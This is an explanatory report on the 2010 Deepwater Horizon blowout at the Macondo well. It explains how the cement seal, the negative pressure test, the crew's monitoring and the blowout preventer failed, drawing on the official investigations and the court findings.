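# Deepwater Horizon and the correlated failure of its well-control barriers

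## What happened at the Macondo well, and what was meant to prevent it?

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico had a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas. The well lay about 50 miles off Louisiana under nearly 5,000 feet of water. The oil company BP had hired a floating rig, the Deepwater Horizon, to drill it. The crew had finished drilling and were sealing the well so that the rig could move to its next job. Gas reached the rig and exploded, killing eleven people. The rig burned for a day and a half and then sank. Oil ran into the Gulf for 87 days in the largest offshore spill in US history.

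Four safeguards should have prevented the blowout, but all of them failed within about a day. Cement at the bottom of the well should have sealed it, and a pressure test should have shown whether the cement held. The crew should have noticed from their instruments that oil and gas were entering the well. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, should then have closed the well.

### How drillers control a deepwater well

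Oil and gas lie in the pores of buried rock, under the weight of the rock and water above. Their pressure, which drillers call pore pressure, can exceed 10,000 pounds per square inch (psi) in a deepwater reservoir, about 300 times the pressure in a car tyre. A well drilled into that rock gives the oil and gas a path to escape.

What holds them back during drilling is the weight of a liquid. The crew pumps drilling mud, a dense blend of fluids and weighting agents, down through the drill pipe. It leaves through holes in the drill bit and returns to the rig through the annulus, the gap around the pipe, carrying crushed rock with it. The mud fills the well from top to bottom, and the column presses on the rock with a force that depends only on its density and its height:

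pressure (psi) = 0.052 × density (pounds per gallon) × height (feet)

Seawater weighs about 8.6 pounds per gallon (ppg), and the drilling mud at Macondo weighed 14 ppg or a little more. When the column of fluid in the well presses harder than the fluids in the rock, the well is overbalanced and nothing flows in. When it presses less hard, the well is underbalanced, and only a seal keeps the oil and gas out. An unwanted flow into the well is called a kick, and a kick that nobody controls becomes a blowout.

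The mud can also be too heavy. Above the fracture pressure, the rock cracks and mud drains into it. Losing mud is expensive, and it is dangerous because the shortened column may no longer hold back the oil. Drillers therefore keep the mud's pressure between the pore pressure and the fracture pressure. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that this window had become narrow at the bottom of the well. BP's engineers needed mud of about 14.0 ppg to balance the reservoir. Circulating that mud while drilling deeper would have put as much pressure on the rock as a still column of nearly 14.5 ppg mud, and the rock had already cracked once, on 9 April. BP stopped at 18,360 feet below sea level, short of the planned 20,200.

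When the mud needed at the bottom of the hole would crack weaker rock higher up, the crew lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and cements it in place so that drilling can continue. Each new string of casing has to pass through the previous one, so the well narrows from three feet or more across at the seabed to ten inches or less at the bottom. Cementers pump liquid cement down the inside of the string. Most of it flows out at the bottom and rises into the annulus around the casing, where it sets. A little stays in the lowest stretch of the casing, the shoe track. Once hard, the cement should block flow to the surface both outside and inside the casing.

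The riser is a wide steel pipe that runs between the seabed and the rig, and at Macondo it was about a mile long. It brings the mud back up, and the mud standing in it adds to the pressure on the bottom of the well. The blowout preventer sits at the foot of the riser, clamped to the top of the well. The Deepwater Horizon's was nearly 57 feet tall and weighed about 400 tons. It had two annular preventers, thick rubber rings that could squeeze shut around the drill pipe, and five sets of steel rams below them. One of these, the blind shear ram, could cut through the pipe and seal the well. The crew could close it from the rig, and an automatic system called the deadman was meant to close it if the rig's power, signals and hydraulic supply were all lost.

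A blowout preventer is usually open because pipe, mud and tools have to pass through it. Its rams take 40 seconds to a minute to close. Gas expands as it rises, and at Macondo a barrel of gas at the seabed could have expanded more than a hundredfold by the time it reached the rig. If a crew notices a kick late, gas may therefore already be above the rams and rising toward the rig when they close.

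### Who was responsible for what

BP bought the lease in March 2008 for a little over $34 million. Anadarko and MOEX later took stakes of 25% and 10% in the well. As operator, BP designed the well and specified in detail how to drill it, but contractors did most of the physical work. Of the 126 people aboard the rig on 20 April, seven worked for BP. Two of them were well site leaders, who directed operations in alternating 12-hour shifts and answered to a team in Houston.

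Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon and employed 79 of those aboard, including the drillers, who ran the machinery and were primarily responsible for watching for kicks. It was also responsible for maintaining the blowout preventer. Halliburton designed and pumped the cement. Its subsidiary Sperry Drilling collected data from its own sensors on the rig and supplied two mudloggers, technicians who monitored those data for kicks. Halliburton was therefore involved, directly or through its subsidiary, in two of the safeguards, the cement and the monitoring of the well.

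The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), a division of the US Department of the Interior. It had approved BP's exploration plan, drilling permit and later changes of plan. A month after the blowout, the Interior Secretary ordered the MMS to be broken up because it both regulated drilling and collected the government's oil revenue.

### Barriers, and the plan for leaving the well

In this report, a barrier is anything meant to stop oil and gas from escaping a well, whether a physical seal, a test or an action by the crew. Some engineers use the word only for seals, but much of a well's safety also depends on tests and the crew's actions. Defence in depth means relying on several barriers so that the well stays safe even if some of them fail. The National Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) divides the physical barriers into two groups. The primary barriers are inside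 the well: the mud, the casing, the cement and any extra plugs. The secondary barrier is the blowout preventer, for use when oil or gas has got past the primary barriers.

BP and Transocean both had a policy that the well should always have at least two barriers, so that no single failure could release the oil. An open blowout preventer counted as one, on the assumption that the crew could close it. That assumption did little harm while heavy mud filled the well, but it mattered a great deal once the mud came out.

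The mud had to come out for temporary abandonment, which means sealing a drilled well so that the rig can leave and a production facility can take over later. The Deepwater Horizon would take its riser and blowout preventer with it, so the well needed seals that could stay behind. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014), the rules required a second plug near the top of the well, in addition to the cement at the bottom. This plug had to be at least 100 feet long and no more than 1,000 feet below the seabed, unless the regulator, the MMS, agreed to something else. BP asked to put its plug about 3,300 feet below the seabed, and the MMS agreed. BP made the plug 300 feet long to compensate for the depth, and decided to set it in seawater because it thought cement set better there than in mud.

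So the crew would first have to replace the mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level, through the whole riser and the upper part of the well, a step drillers call displacement. By the formula above, replacing 8,367 feet of 14.0 ppg mud with 8.6 ppg seawater lowers the pressure at the bottom by 0.052 × 5.4 × 8,367, or about 2,350 psi, which matches the National Commission's figure. The full column of seawater and mud would then average about 11.5 ppg, well below the 14.0 ppg that the engineers thought they needed to balance the reservoir. BP intended this. A well left for months with seawater in its upper part and no riser above it has to rely on its seals, and BP planned to have two.

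BP's procedure created a risk by removing the mud before setting the upper plug. The National Commission pointed out that during the hours between these steps, the blowout preventer would be open and the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier inside the casing between the reservoir and the rig. BP could have set the upper plug first, set a mechanical plug, or put heavier mud in the lower part of the well. The Commission could not find out why BP did none of these.

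Under the two-barrier policy, the well still had two barriers, the cement and the blowout preventer. But according to the Chief Counsel's team, a ram in the preventer becomes a barrier only when it closes. For that to happen, someone must notice the kick and decide to act in time, and the machinery must work against whatever is flowing through it by then. The case for trusting the cement was not much stronger. It rested on a negative pressure test, in which the crew deliberately lowers the pressure inside the well and watches whether anything leaks in. This was the only test run at Macondo that would have checked the cement at the bottom, and federal rules did not require it.

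### From the last casing to the sinking

The times below come from the National Commission and its Chief Counsel.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April, early afternoon | The last string of casing reaches its final position. |
| 20 April, 12:40 a.m. | The cementers finish pumping. BP and Halliburton judge the job a success. |
| 10:43 a.m. | A BP engineer e-mails the abandonment procedure to the team. The well site leaders have not seen this version before. |
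| Noon | The casing passes a positive pressure test, which checks for leaks outwards and does not test the cement at the bottom. |
| 5 p.m. to 8 p.m. | The negative pressure test gives readings that point to a leak. BP's well site leaders and the Transocean crew decide that the well has passed. |
| 8:02 p.m. | The crew begins replacing the mud in the riser with seawater. |
| About 8:50 p.m. | The well becomes underbalanced, and oil and gas start to flow in. |
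| 9:01 p.m. | The pressure in the drill pipe begins to rise when it should be falling. |
| 9:40 to 9:43 p.m. | Mud spews onto the rig floor. The crew starts to close the blowout preventer, but gas is already above it. |
| 9:49 p.m. | The first explosion. |
| 22 April | The rig sinks, about 36 hours after the explosions. |

Oil and gas had been flowing for almost an hour before anyone on the rig responded. After the first explosion, a crew member pressed the button that should have cut the pipe, sealed the well and released the rig, but nothing happened. The automatic deadman system did not seal the well either.

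Eleven men died and 115 people left the rig alive. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) puts the number of injured at 17, counting those who went straight to hospital. The National Academy of Engineering reports 16 serious injuries. Many more people sought treatment later, and at the end of 2014 Transocean still listed 63 claims for bodily injury.

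The volume of oil is less certain, since nobody could meter a broken well a mile down and BP's penalties depended on the figure. Estimates before the federal court ranged from about 3.2 million to 5 million barrels (42 US gallons each). The Academy used nearly 5 million. The Chemical Safety Board, writing after the court ruled in 2015, used 4 million.

### Who investigated, and with what interest

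BP and Transocean each investigated the accident while facing claims that could run to billions of dollars. BP published its *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* in September 2010. Its outgoing chief executive, Tony Hayward, said the findings pointed to "a series of complex events, rather than a single mistake or failure", and named Halliburton and Transocean alongside his own company. The Miami Herald (2010) also quoted a critic who said the report "bends over backwards to spread the blame around". Transocean's *Macondo Well Incident* (2011) followed in June. Transocean had maintained the blowout preventer, but its investigators had fuller results from the tests on the recovered device than most other investigators did.

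President Obama created the National Commission in May 2010 and gave it six months from its first meeting to report. It had no commercial stake, but it also had no power to compel testimony, so Chief Counsel Bartlit's team depended on the companies' cooperation, which it thought it had largely received. The Commission and its Chief Counsel both finished their reports before the forensic examination of the blowout preventer was complete, and they left open why the preventer had failed.

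The US Coast Guard and the offshore regulator, the recently renamed MMS, formed the federal Joint Investigation Team, so half of the team was investigating a well that its own agency had approved. The Interior Secretary, whose department had included the MMS, also asked the National Academy of Engineering for a study. The Academy convened 15 outside experts and had their report peer-reviewed.

The Chemical Safety Board is an independent federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents and makes recommendations. It started its investigation late, in July 2010, at the request of Congress, and then spent years in court because Transocean denied that the Board had jurisdiction. Because it didn't finish until 2016, the Board could draw on company records and sworn testimony from the civil litigation, and on the last round of tests on the blowout preventer. Where it disagrees with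 earlier investigators about the blowout preventer, it usually had better evidence.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana heard the litigation. The court could compel evidence, but its job was to divide legal fault and set penalties, which is narrower than explaining why the barriers failed.

None of these investigations could fully reconstruct what the crew saw. The complete record from the drillers' instruments sank with the rig, leaving only the Sperry data that had been sent ashore. Several of the men who made the decisive judgements that evening died in the accident.

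## Why did the cement fail to seal the well?

Everyone involved accepts that the cement at the bottom of the Macondo well failed. Even Halliburton, which designed and pumped it, did not dispute this at trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). In the weeks before the blowout, BP and Halliburton made a series of choices that raised the odds of a bad seal, most of them to keep the fragile rock from cracking again. Investigators still disagree about which of these choices contributed to the failure.

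### How cement reaches the bottom of a well

To isolate the oil and gas, the cement has to fill the annulus across the oil-bearing rock and for some distance above and below it. It also has to push out all the mud, because a leftover streak of mud, called a channel, gives gas a path. Then it has to set hard at the well's temperature and pressure, which the National Academies put at about 245°F and 13,300 psi at the bottom of Macondo.

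According to the National Commission's Chief Counsel, the crew first circulated mud to clean the well. Cementers then sent down a water-based liquid called spacer to keep the oil-based mud away from the cement. The cement followed, then more spacer, and finally enough mud to push it all into place. One rubber plug traveled just ahead of the cement and another just behind it to wipe mud off the casing walls.

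Near the bottom, the cement passes through the float collar, a short section of pipe with two one-way valves. The first plug lands on the collar and bursts, which lets the cement flow through the shoe track, out of the end of the casing and up the annulus. The second plug stays intact and blocks the pipe, so the pump pressure jumps and the cementers stop pumping. The valves should then keep the cement in the annulus from flowing back into the casing while it sets. The last few barrels of cement, which are the most likely to contain mud, stay in the shoe track.

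The cementers cannot see any of this. They know only how much liquid has gone down the well, how much has come back and how hard the pumps are working.

### A design built around lost mud

The narrow pressure window that had stopped the drilling early also limited the cement job. According to the National Academies, mud of 12.6 to 13.1 ppg could hold back the oil-bearing sands, but a layer of salt water above them required 14.1 ppg. The oil sands would crack at about 14.3 ppg. That left a margin of 0.2 ppg, or about 190 psi at 18,000 feet (0.052 × 0.2 × 18,000), out of a total of more than 13,000 psi.

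Friction from moving liquid could use up that margin by itself. BP's team wanted to keep the pressure during cementing below that of a still column of liquid weighing about 14.5 ppg, a limit slightly above the Academies' estimate of the rock's breaking point. The well had already lost some 16,000 barrels of mud into the rock, which cost more than $13 million in rig time and materials. If the rock cracked again during cementing, cement would drain into it and leave too little around the casing.

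BP responded by using less cement. Halliburton pumped about 60 barrels, enough to reach 503 feet above the highest oil or gas zone that BP had identified. Federal rules required 500 feet, and BP's guidance required 1,000 feet unless the team would check the result with a cement evaluation log, a survey by instruments lowered into the well. A small volume leaves little room for error because a few barrels of stray mud contaminate a larger share of it.

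BP also had the cement pumped slowly, at four barrels a minute or less, although faster cement clears mud out of the annulus better. BP and Halliburton chose to lighten most of the cement from 16.7 ppg to 14.5 ppg with nitrogen bubbles. A BP specialist had warned in March that the oil in the mud could make such foam break down.

These measures affected one another. Slow pumping meant the cement had to stay liquid for longer, so BP asked for more retarder, a chemical that delays setting but can also destabilise foam. Brian Morel, a BP drilling engineer, wrote on 17 April that he preferred the extra pumping time even "with the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen". The Chief Counsel's team thought BP may well have been right to treat lost mud as the largest single risk, but found no sign that anyone at BP had listed all the risks together or estimated how likely the job was to succeed.

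### Casing, centralizers and circulation

BP lined the well with a "long string", a single run of casing that stretched more than 13,000 feet from the seabed to the bottom of the well. The alternative was a liner, a shorter length hung from the casing above it and connected to the seabed later. With a long string, the cement touches far more mud-coated steel on its way down, the crew cannot easily rotate the pipe to spread the cement, and repairs are harder. A liner also has a mechanical seal at its top, so less depends on the cement.

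The long string would save $7 million to $10 million in later work on the well. BP's engineers also believed it would hold up better over years of production, when trapped fluid can heat up and crush a casing. The District Court found the choice of a long string over a liner reasonable. It also found the choice irrelevant to the blowout, because the oil came up inside the casing, where a liner's seal would not have stopped it.

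The team then had to keep the casing in the middle of the hole. If it leans to one side, cement flows through the wider gap and leaves mud in the narrow one. Centralizers, devices fitted around the casing, hold it away from the rock. BP's September 2009 plan would have required at least 16 and its January 2010 plan at least 11, though for a deeper well and wider pipe. On 31 March Morel asked the supplier, Weatherford, for seven to ten. BP took the six that Weatherford had in stock. Weatherford needed up to ten days to make more.

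On 14 April a simulation by Jesse Gagliano, Halliburton's cementing engineer, showed that the long string could work, but he had assumed that the casing would be well centred. The next day he entered the measured shape of the hole, and the simulation predicted channels with six centralizers, fewer with ten and fewer still with 21. BP's engineers worried mainly that channels would force the cement higher up the annulus and so put more pressure on the rock. They bought 15 more centralizers and flew them to the rig on 16 April.

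The extra centralizers were of a different type, held in place by separate collars that were arriving by boat later that day. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, decided against using them. He feared that they would slip and jam the casing partway down, and said that fitting them would take ten hours. BP did not ask Halliburton to simulate the cement job with the six centralizers it would actually use, or consult the Weatherford technician it had flown out with the extra ones. A BP engineer who agreed with Guide wrote to Morel, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". He thought that, at worst, the crew would have to repair the cement by punching holes in the casing and squeezing in more.

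Gagliano ran the simulation again on 18 April, and it predicted channels in the cement and a "SEVERE" potential for gas flow. By the time he attached the report to an e-mail that evening, the crew had been lowering the casing since 3:30 a.m. The report showed the channels as unexplained jagged lines on a diagram. It also assumed seven evenly spaced centralizers and the wrong reservoir pressure. Halliburton later insisted that correct inputs would give the same answer, but the Chief Counsel's team noted that the company did not produce a corrected run.

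BP also cut short the cleaning of the well. Halliburton recommends circulating mud until the mud from the bottom has returned to the rig, which removes debris, loosens mud that has turned to gel and lets the crew check the bottom mud for gas. At Macondo this would have taken 2,760 barrels and up to 12 hours. The crew circulated about 350 barrels because BP feared that more would crack the rock. BP notes that the crew did a full circulation on 16 April, before lowering the casing, and that the cement job moved another 1,020 barrels. Neither point resolves the concern about debris that the casing stirred up on its way down.

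### The trouble with the float valves

While the crew lowers the casing, a small tube props the two float valves open so that mud can flow up through them. Afterwards the crew has to "convert" the valves by forcing the tube out. They pump mud down, a ball blocks the bottom of the tube, and the mud can leave only through two small holes in the tube's side. When the flow is fast enough, the difference in pressure snaps the pins holding the tube, which drops away and lets the valves spring shut. For the collar at Macondo, conversion required a flow of about six barrels a minute and a pressure difference of 500 to 700 psi.

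BP's drilling plan of 15 April set two incompatible flow rates: at least eight barrels a minute to convert the valves, and three to protect the rock. Weatherford could have supplied a collar that converted at a lower flow, but BP seems not to have noticed the conflict.

On the afternoon of 19 April, the crew could not get mud to flow, probably because debris had blocked the casing. They raised the pressure nine times over two hours. At 3,142 psi something gave way and mud began to move. Morel told Weatherford by e-mail that they were "still not sure what we blew yet". Weatherford had warned him that about 1,300 psi could force the ball out of the tube and leave the valves open. The flow never rose above 4.3 barrels a minute.

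Pumping four barrels a minute through the well then took only 340 psi, although the mud contractor had predicted 570. The crew changed pumps and got 396 psi. They looked for a leak in one valve, found none, and concluded that the gauge was probably faulty. Guide told the rig to go ahead with the cement. BP later attributed the discrepancy to the prediction.

After the job, the crew opened the well at the top to see whether cement was flowing back through the valves. They saw 5.5 barrels, about what they expected, and then the flow stopped. This proved very little because the cement weighed almost the same as the mud, so only about 38 psi was pushing it back, too little to produce a reliably visible flow. BP's consultants found in later tests that sudden surges could have converted the valves. The Chief Counsel's team replied that if so, it happened by luck.

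### Four foam tests

The nitrogen bubbles in the cement have to stay small and evenly spread until it sets. If they merge, the cement may become porous enough to let oil and gas through. To test for this, a laboratory foams a sample, lets it harden in a cylinder and measures the density at the top and bottom. Both densities should be close to the target of 14.5 ppg. Halliburton ran four such tests before the blowout. The Chief Counsel's team reconstructed the dates from laboratory records, and "stirring" means heating and stirring the liquid cement before foaming it.

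| Test | Top (ppg) | Bottom (ppg) | Stirring | When BP received the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | None | Not before the job |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | 2 hours | 8 March, wrongly marked as unstirred |
| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | 1.5 hours | Never |
| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | 3 hours | 26 April, six days after the blowout |

The first three samples failed. Whether the fourth passed is arguable, because its two ends matched in weight but were both heavier than they should have been. Specialists told the Chief Counsel's team that stirring the cement for three hours made a pass more likely, and that cementers in the field do not usually stir cement before foaming it.

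It is unclear whether anyone at Halliburton had looked at the fourth result before pumping began that evening. The company first said publicly that the test took 48 hours, which would have meant it finished after the job. It later produced a log of an automatic e-mail notifying Gagliano at 4:14 p.m. on 19 April that the tests were finished. It offered no evidence that he or anyone else had read the result and refused to make witnesses available on the subject.

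Halliburton argued that the February tests used about twice as much retarder as the final recipe and that its laboratory had run the 13 April test incorrectly. But every result the company had in mid-April indicated an unstable foam, and it neither changed the recipe nor told BP. After the blowout, Chevron's laboratory tested the same recipe for the Commission, using the same kinds of ingredients from different batches. None of its nine stability tests produced a stable foam.

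The dry cement was left over from an earlier BP well, and BP would have had to pay to dispose of it and buy more. Nobody had intended to foam it at the earlier well, and it contained an additive for removing bubbles. Halliburton's procedures advised against using that additive in foamed cement. The District Court concluded that the additive and the extra retarder together had made the foam unstable, and it blamed both BP and Halliburton.

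BP could have caught the problem. It had received one failed result by 8 March. Morel had complained that Gagliano left his tests until the last minute, and BP had asked Halliburton to replace him. A consultant who reviewed Halliburton's work for BP in 2007 had called its laboratory reports hard to evaluate and often incomplete. BP still let the job start without a passing test. A BP representative told the Chief Counsel's team, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests".

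### Why the team called the job a success

During the cement job, as much liquid came back to the rig as went down. Drillers call this full returns, and the team most wanted to see it because it meant the rock had not cracked. But it gave them almost no information about the seal, because full returns cannot show exactly where the cement went, whether it left channels of mud behind, whether mud mixed into it, or whether the foamed cement stayed stable.

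The other signs that the cement job had gone well were weak too. The pump pressure rose by about 100 psi near the end, which the team attributed to lifting heavy cement up the annulus. One outside expert called a rise that small "nearly unreadable". The second plug landed on schedule, but the first had landed nine barrels early. That may mean mud had slipped past it into the cement, and nine barrels is a lot in a 60-barrel job.

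A cement evaluation log would have given more direct evidence. Technicians lower a tool that sends sound through the casing, and the echoes differ depending on whether cement or liquid lies behind the steel. The oilfield company Schlumberger had a team waiting on the rig to run the log. But BP had decided on 15 April to run it only if the cement job showed signs of losses, and Schlumberger's team flew home at about 11:15 a.m. on 20 April. The Chief Counsel's team estimated that the log would have cost about $128,000 and that skipping it saved BP about eight hours. The District Court cites a BP manager's estimate of 10 to 12 hours, with about $400,000 for Schlumberger's time on top of the $128,000. Schlumberger estimated a total cost of under $200,000.

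Most operators would not have run a log at this stage. They usually wait until another rig comes to prepare the well for production, partly because the tool works best once the cement has fully hardened, which can take more than 48 hours. The Chief Counsel's team still thought BP should have run one because the cement job was delicate and BP's next steps would depend heavily on it. The court called the decision not to run a log a substantial cause of the blowout, reasoning that a log would have shown that the top of the cement was in the wrong place.

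A cement log might have missed the fault if it lay only in the shoe track or the annulus beside it, because the logging tool could not pass the float collar. The pressure test planned for that afternoon would check the whole seal, and Morel and others had felt able to go ahead on the 19th partly because they knew about this test.

### What went wrong at the bottom

Investigators broadly agree that the oil and gas entered near the bottom of the casing and came up the inside. When a relief well reached the upper annulus in September 2010, there was no oil or gas there, so the cement higher up had apparently held.

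BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* blamed the nitrogen-foamed cement in the annulus. According to the report, nitrogen escaped from this cement and oil and gas passed through it, then got past both the cement in the shoe track and the float valves. Unstable foam does not directly explain why the shoe track cement failed, because that cement should have been unfoamed. BP suggested at trial that escaped nitrogen had contaminated it or that it had not yet set.

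Halliburton at first blamed BP's shortage of centralizers. The Chief Counsel's team would not accept this without a corrected simulation, nor did it accept BP's assurance that the centralizers had made no difference. At the 2013 trial, Halliburton's expert, Gene Beck, argued instead that the casing had landed in debris and buckled. He said that when the blockage gave way at 3,142 psi, the ball burst out of its tube, the valves stayed open, and the pressure surge split the shoe track below them. In his account, the cement then escaped through the split, and none reached the oil sands lower down.

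The District Court accepted Beck's account. A split would explain why mud moved so easily afterwards, and open valves would explain why pressure from the reservoir reached the drill pipe during the next day's test. On this view the foam was unstable, but neither it nor the shortage of centralizers caused the blowout, even though these are the best-documented mistakes at Macondo. However, nobody has seen the split; the judge inferred it from pressure readings. He conceded that Beck's account, like BP's, could look like an unlikely chain of failures. BP's expert had matched much of the recorded data with a computer model that had no split, but he never tried modeling one.

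The National Academies proposed a mechanism that could have occurred without a split or a bad recipe. Foam that weighs 14.5 ppg under 13,300 psi weighs only about 6 ppg near the surface, where the gas expands to fill 66% of the foam's volume. The cementers pumped ordinary cement of 16.7 ppg on top of this lighter foam. The heavier cement probably sank into or through the foam, leaving foamed cement in the shoe track. Foamed cement is only about a third as strong as ordinary cement.

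Mud contamination is another possible cause. Mud could have entered the shoe track past the plugs, back through open valves, or from the open hole below, where heavy cement can sink and displace lighter mud upward. Chevron's tests are some evidence against this explanation, because the cement still hardened adequately with 25% mud in it. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Interim Report on Causes of the Deepwater Horizon Oil Rig Blowout* (2010) also raised the possibility that the rock had cracked during cementing, although the full returns make that less likely.

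Little usable physical evidence is available to decide between these accounts. The cement left on the rig sank with it. Halliburton's laboratory kept about 1.5 gallons of the dry mix, but by early 2011 specialists thought it had probably degraded too far to give a conclusive result. The cement in the annulus is still in the well, and the Chief Counsel's team knew of no plan to examine it. The blowout and the work to stop it may also have destroyed any useful evidence in that cement.

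## Why did the pressure test and the crew's monitoring miss the leak?

The negative pressure test detected the leak. For about three hours on the evening of 20 April, its readings showed that something was entering the Macondo well from below, but the men running the test persuaded themselves that the well had passed. They then pumped out the mud that was holding back the oil and gas. Signs of the leak returned within the hour, but the crew did not try to close the well until mud was spilling onto the rig floor.

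### How a negative pressure test works

The test checks whether the well will stay sealed after the rig leaves. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well to what it will be once the riser and its mud are gone, but keeps the blowout preventer closed and the mud available. If a seal leaks, they find out while they can still restore the pressure.

At Macondo, that meant reducing the pressure on the cement at the bottom of the well by about 2,350 psi (0.052 × 5.4 × 8,367), the same drop that replacing mud with seawater down to 8,367 feet below sea level would cause.

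The crew created this condition without emptying the riser. They ran the drill pipe down to 8,367 feet and pumped seawater through it, which pushed the mud in the upper part of the well up past the blowout preventer. Then they closed an annular preventer, which sealed a rubber ring around the pipe. The ring carried the weight of the mud in the riser, and only the seawater in the drill pipe still pressed on the well below.

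The crew could read the well's pressure at the top of the drill pipe or at the top of the kill line, a narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. Both pipes open into the same closed space. The National Commission's Chief Counsel compared them to two straws in one glass of water. With seawater in both pipes, the pressure readings should match.

To run the test, the crew opens a valve at the top of one of these pipes and lets fluid out until the pressure reaches zero, which drillers call bleeding off. A few barrels come out because the fluid in the well expands slightly as the pressure drops. The well passes if the pressure then stays at zero with the valve closed and nothing flows with the valve open. If the pressure builds again or the flow continues, fluid is getting in from outside.

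### A spacer made from leftovers

As in the cement job, the crew needed a spacer, this time to separate the seawater from the mud. On the rig, BP had two unused batches of lost circulation material, a thick fluid that clots in cracked rock and stops mud from draining away. If BP had discarded them unused, it would have had to ship them ashore and pay to treat them as hazardous waste, but an exemption for drilling fluids would let it dump them in the sea once they had passed through the well. BP therefore had the two batches blended and used them as the spacer.

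That also determined how much spacer BP used. About 200 barrels is usually enough, but BP pumped 454. (BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* gives the same total, made up of 424 barrels of spacer and 30 of fresh water.) The Chief Counsel's team found no evidence that anyone in the industry had previously used or tested such a mixture as a spacer. M-I SWACO, the contractor that supplied the mud, had warned BP that the mixture could congeal in small openings. BP's investigators cite testimony that M-I SWACO had also reviewed and recommended the mixture.

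The spacer, at 16 ppg, was nearly twice as dense as the seawater that was supposed to push it up, so some of it probably sank back through the water. BP's investigators calculated that even without any mixing, the bottom of the spacer would have been only 12 feet above the blowout preventer. Transocean and at least one independent expert calculated that it never rose that far. This left heavy, sticky fluid near the opening of the kill line.

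### Three hours of readings

The readings below come from the Chief Counsel's team, which reconstructed them from the surviving Sperry data and from witnesses.

| Time | What the crew did | Drill pipe | Kill line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 p.m. | Closed the annular preventer | 2,325 psi, about 700 psi too high | 1,250 psi |
| 4:55 p.m. | Bled the drill pipe to 1,250 psi to match the kill line, then opened the kill line to the well | Jumped to 1,400 psi | Fell to 645 psi |
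| 4:58 p.m. | Tried to bleed the drill pipe to zero | Stuck at 260 psi, then rose to 1,262 psi | |
| 5:26 p.m. | Tightened the preventer and bled the drill pipe again | Reached zero, then rose to 773 psi | |
| 5:53 p.m. | Bled the well through the kill line | Fell almost to zero, then rose to 1,400 psi over 30 to 40 minutes | Spurted water until the crew closed it |
| After 6:40 p.m. | Bled the kill line and, from about 7:15, watched it for 30 minutes | Stayed at 1,400 psi | Stayed at zero, with no flow |

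The excess pressure at 4:53 suggested that spacer had stayed below the preventer. Nobody in the drill shack, the cabin from which the drillers ran the well, seems to have worked out beforehand what the pressure should be. Two minutes later, the drill pipe and the kill line showed different pressures. The crew carried on, although they could have opened the preventer, pumped more seawater to clear the spacer and started again.

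At about 5:10 p.m. the crew saw that the fluid in the riser was dropping, and some shone a flashlight down to see how much had gone. The annular preventer was not sealing tightly enough around the pipe, so spacer was leaking down past it. BP's investigators estimate that about 50 barrels got through. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's most senior manager on the rig, told the crew to tighten the preventer, and another Transocean supervisor topped up the riser with 20 to 25 barrels of mud, after which the level held.

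Until the crew stopped the leak from above, it could have explained the odd readings. After that, only a leak from below could explain a rise in pressure, and the pressure rose again. Fifteen barrels came out of the drill pipe during the 5:26 bleed, but a simple calculation, which nobody had done, would have predicted three to five.

The 1,400 psi that followed was close to what the reservoir would have produced with no cement in the way, according to a later analysis cited by the Chief Counsel's team. A rough calculation gives a similar result. Mud of 12.6 to 13.1 ppg would have balanced the pressure in the oil sands at about 18,000 feet, so that pressure was about 11,790 to 12,260 psi. The 8,367 feet of seawater and about 9,630 feet of mud above the sands exerted about 10,750 psi. If nothing sealed the bottom of the well, the difference of 1,040 to 1,510 psi should have appeared at the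 top of the drill pipe.

That evening the group in the drill shack set this reading aside and tested again on the kill line. Don Vidrine, the BP well site leader who had just come on shift, insisted on this partly because BP's permit specified the kill line. The Chief Counsel's team thought the drill pipe readings had also worried him. Less than a barrel of fluid came out of the line, then nothing more for half an hour. Taken alone, this was a pass, and the group accepted it even though the drill pipe was still at 1,400 psi.

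The drill pipe and the kill line both led to the same well, so if only one showed pressure, something had probably blocked the other. The spacer is a plausible cause, since its ingredients are meant to plug gaps and the kill line was only about three inches wide, but nobody has proved it. The crew may also have left a valve closed by mistake, mud may have remained in the line, or gas and cold water may have formed hydrates, an ice-like solid that later hampered efforts to contain the spill. Whatever blocked the kill line, its zero reading was not a reason to dismiss the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe.

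### The bladder effect

Jason Anderson, the Transocean toolpusher, who supervised the drillers, attributed the 1,400 psi to what he called the "bladder effect". He said the heavy mud in the riser was pushing down on the rubber annular preventer, which passed the pressure into the well below and up the drill pipe. He told the well site leaders that "this happens all the time". Dewey Revette, the driller, apparently said he had seen it too.

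This account comes from three BP employees, well site leaders Vidrine and Bob Kaluza and a trainee, Lee Lambert. Anderson and Revette died that night, and Transocean disputes what the BP men said. Kaluza and Vidrine would not speak to investigators, so the Chief Counsel's team had only BP's interview notes for them, but it found the three accounts consistent and had no evidence against them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board notes that some people from the rig who had invoked their right to silence did not testify until a trial in 2016, after most of the investigations were over.

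A 5,000-foot riser full of 14.0 ppg mud exerts about 1,400 psi more pressure than the same height of seawater (0.052 × 5.4 × 5,000). This happened to match the drill-pipe reading, which seemed to support the theory. Kaluza was still defending the theory less than a week after the blowout, when he relied on this match in an e-mail to BP colleagues.

The bladder effect explanation was wrong. Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team asked said there was no such effect. Even if the preventer's rubber had bulged and squeezed the fluid beneath it, bleeding the well would have released that pressure, and it would not have built up again. The kill line opened into the same space below the preventer, so a real bladder effect should have raised the pressure in the kill line too.

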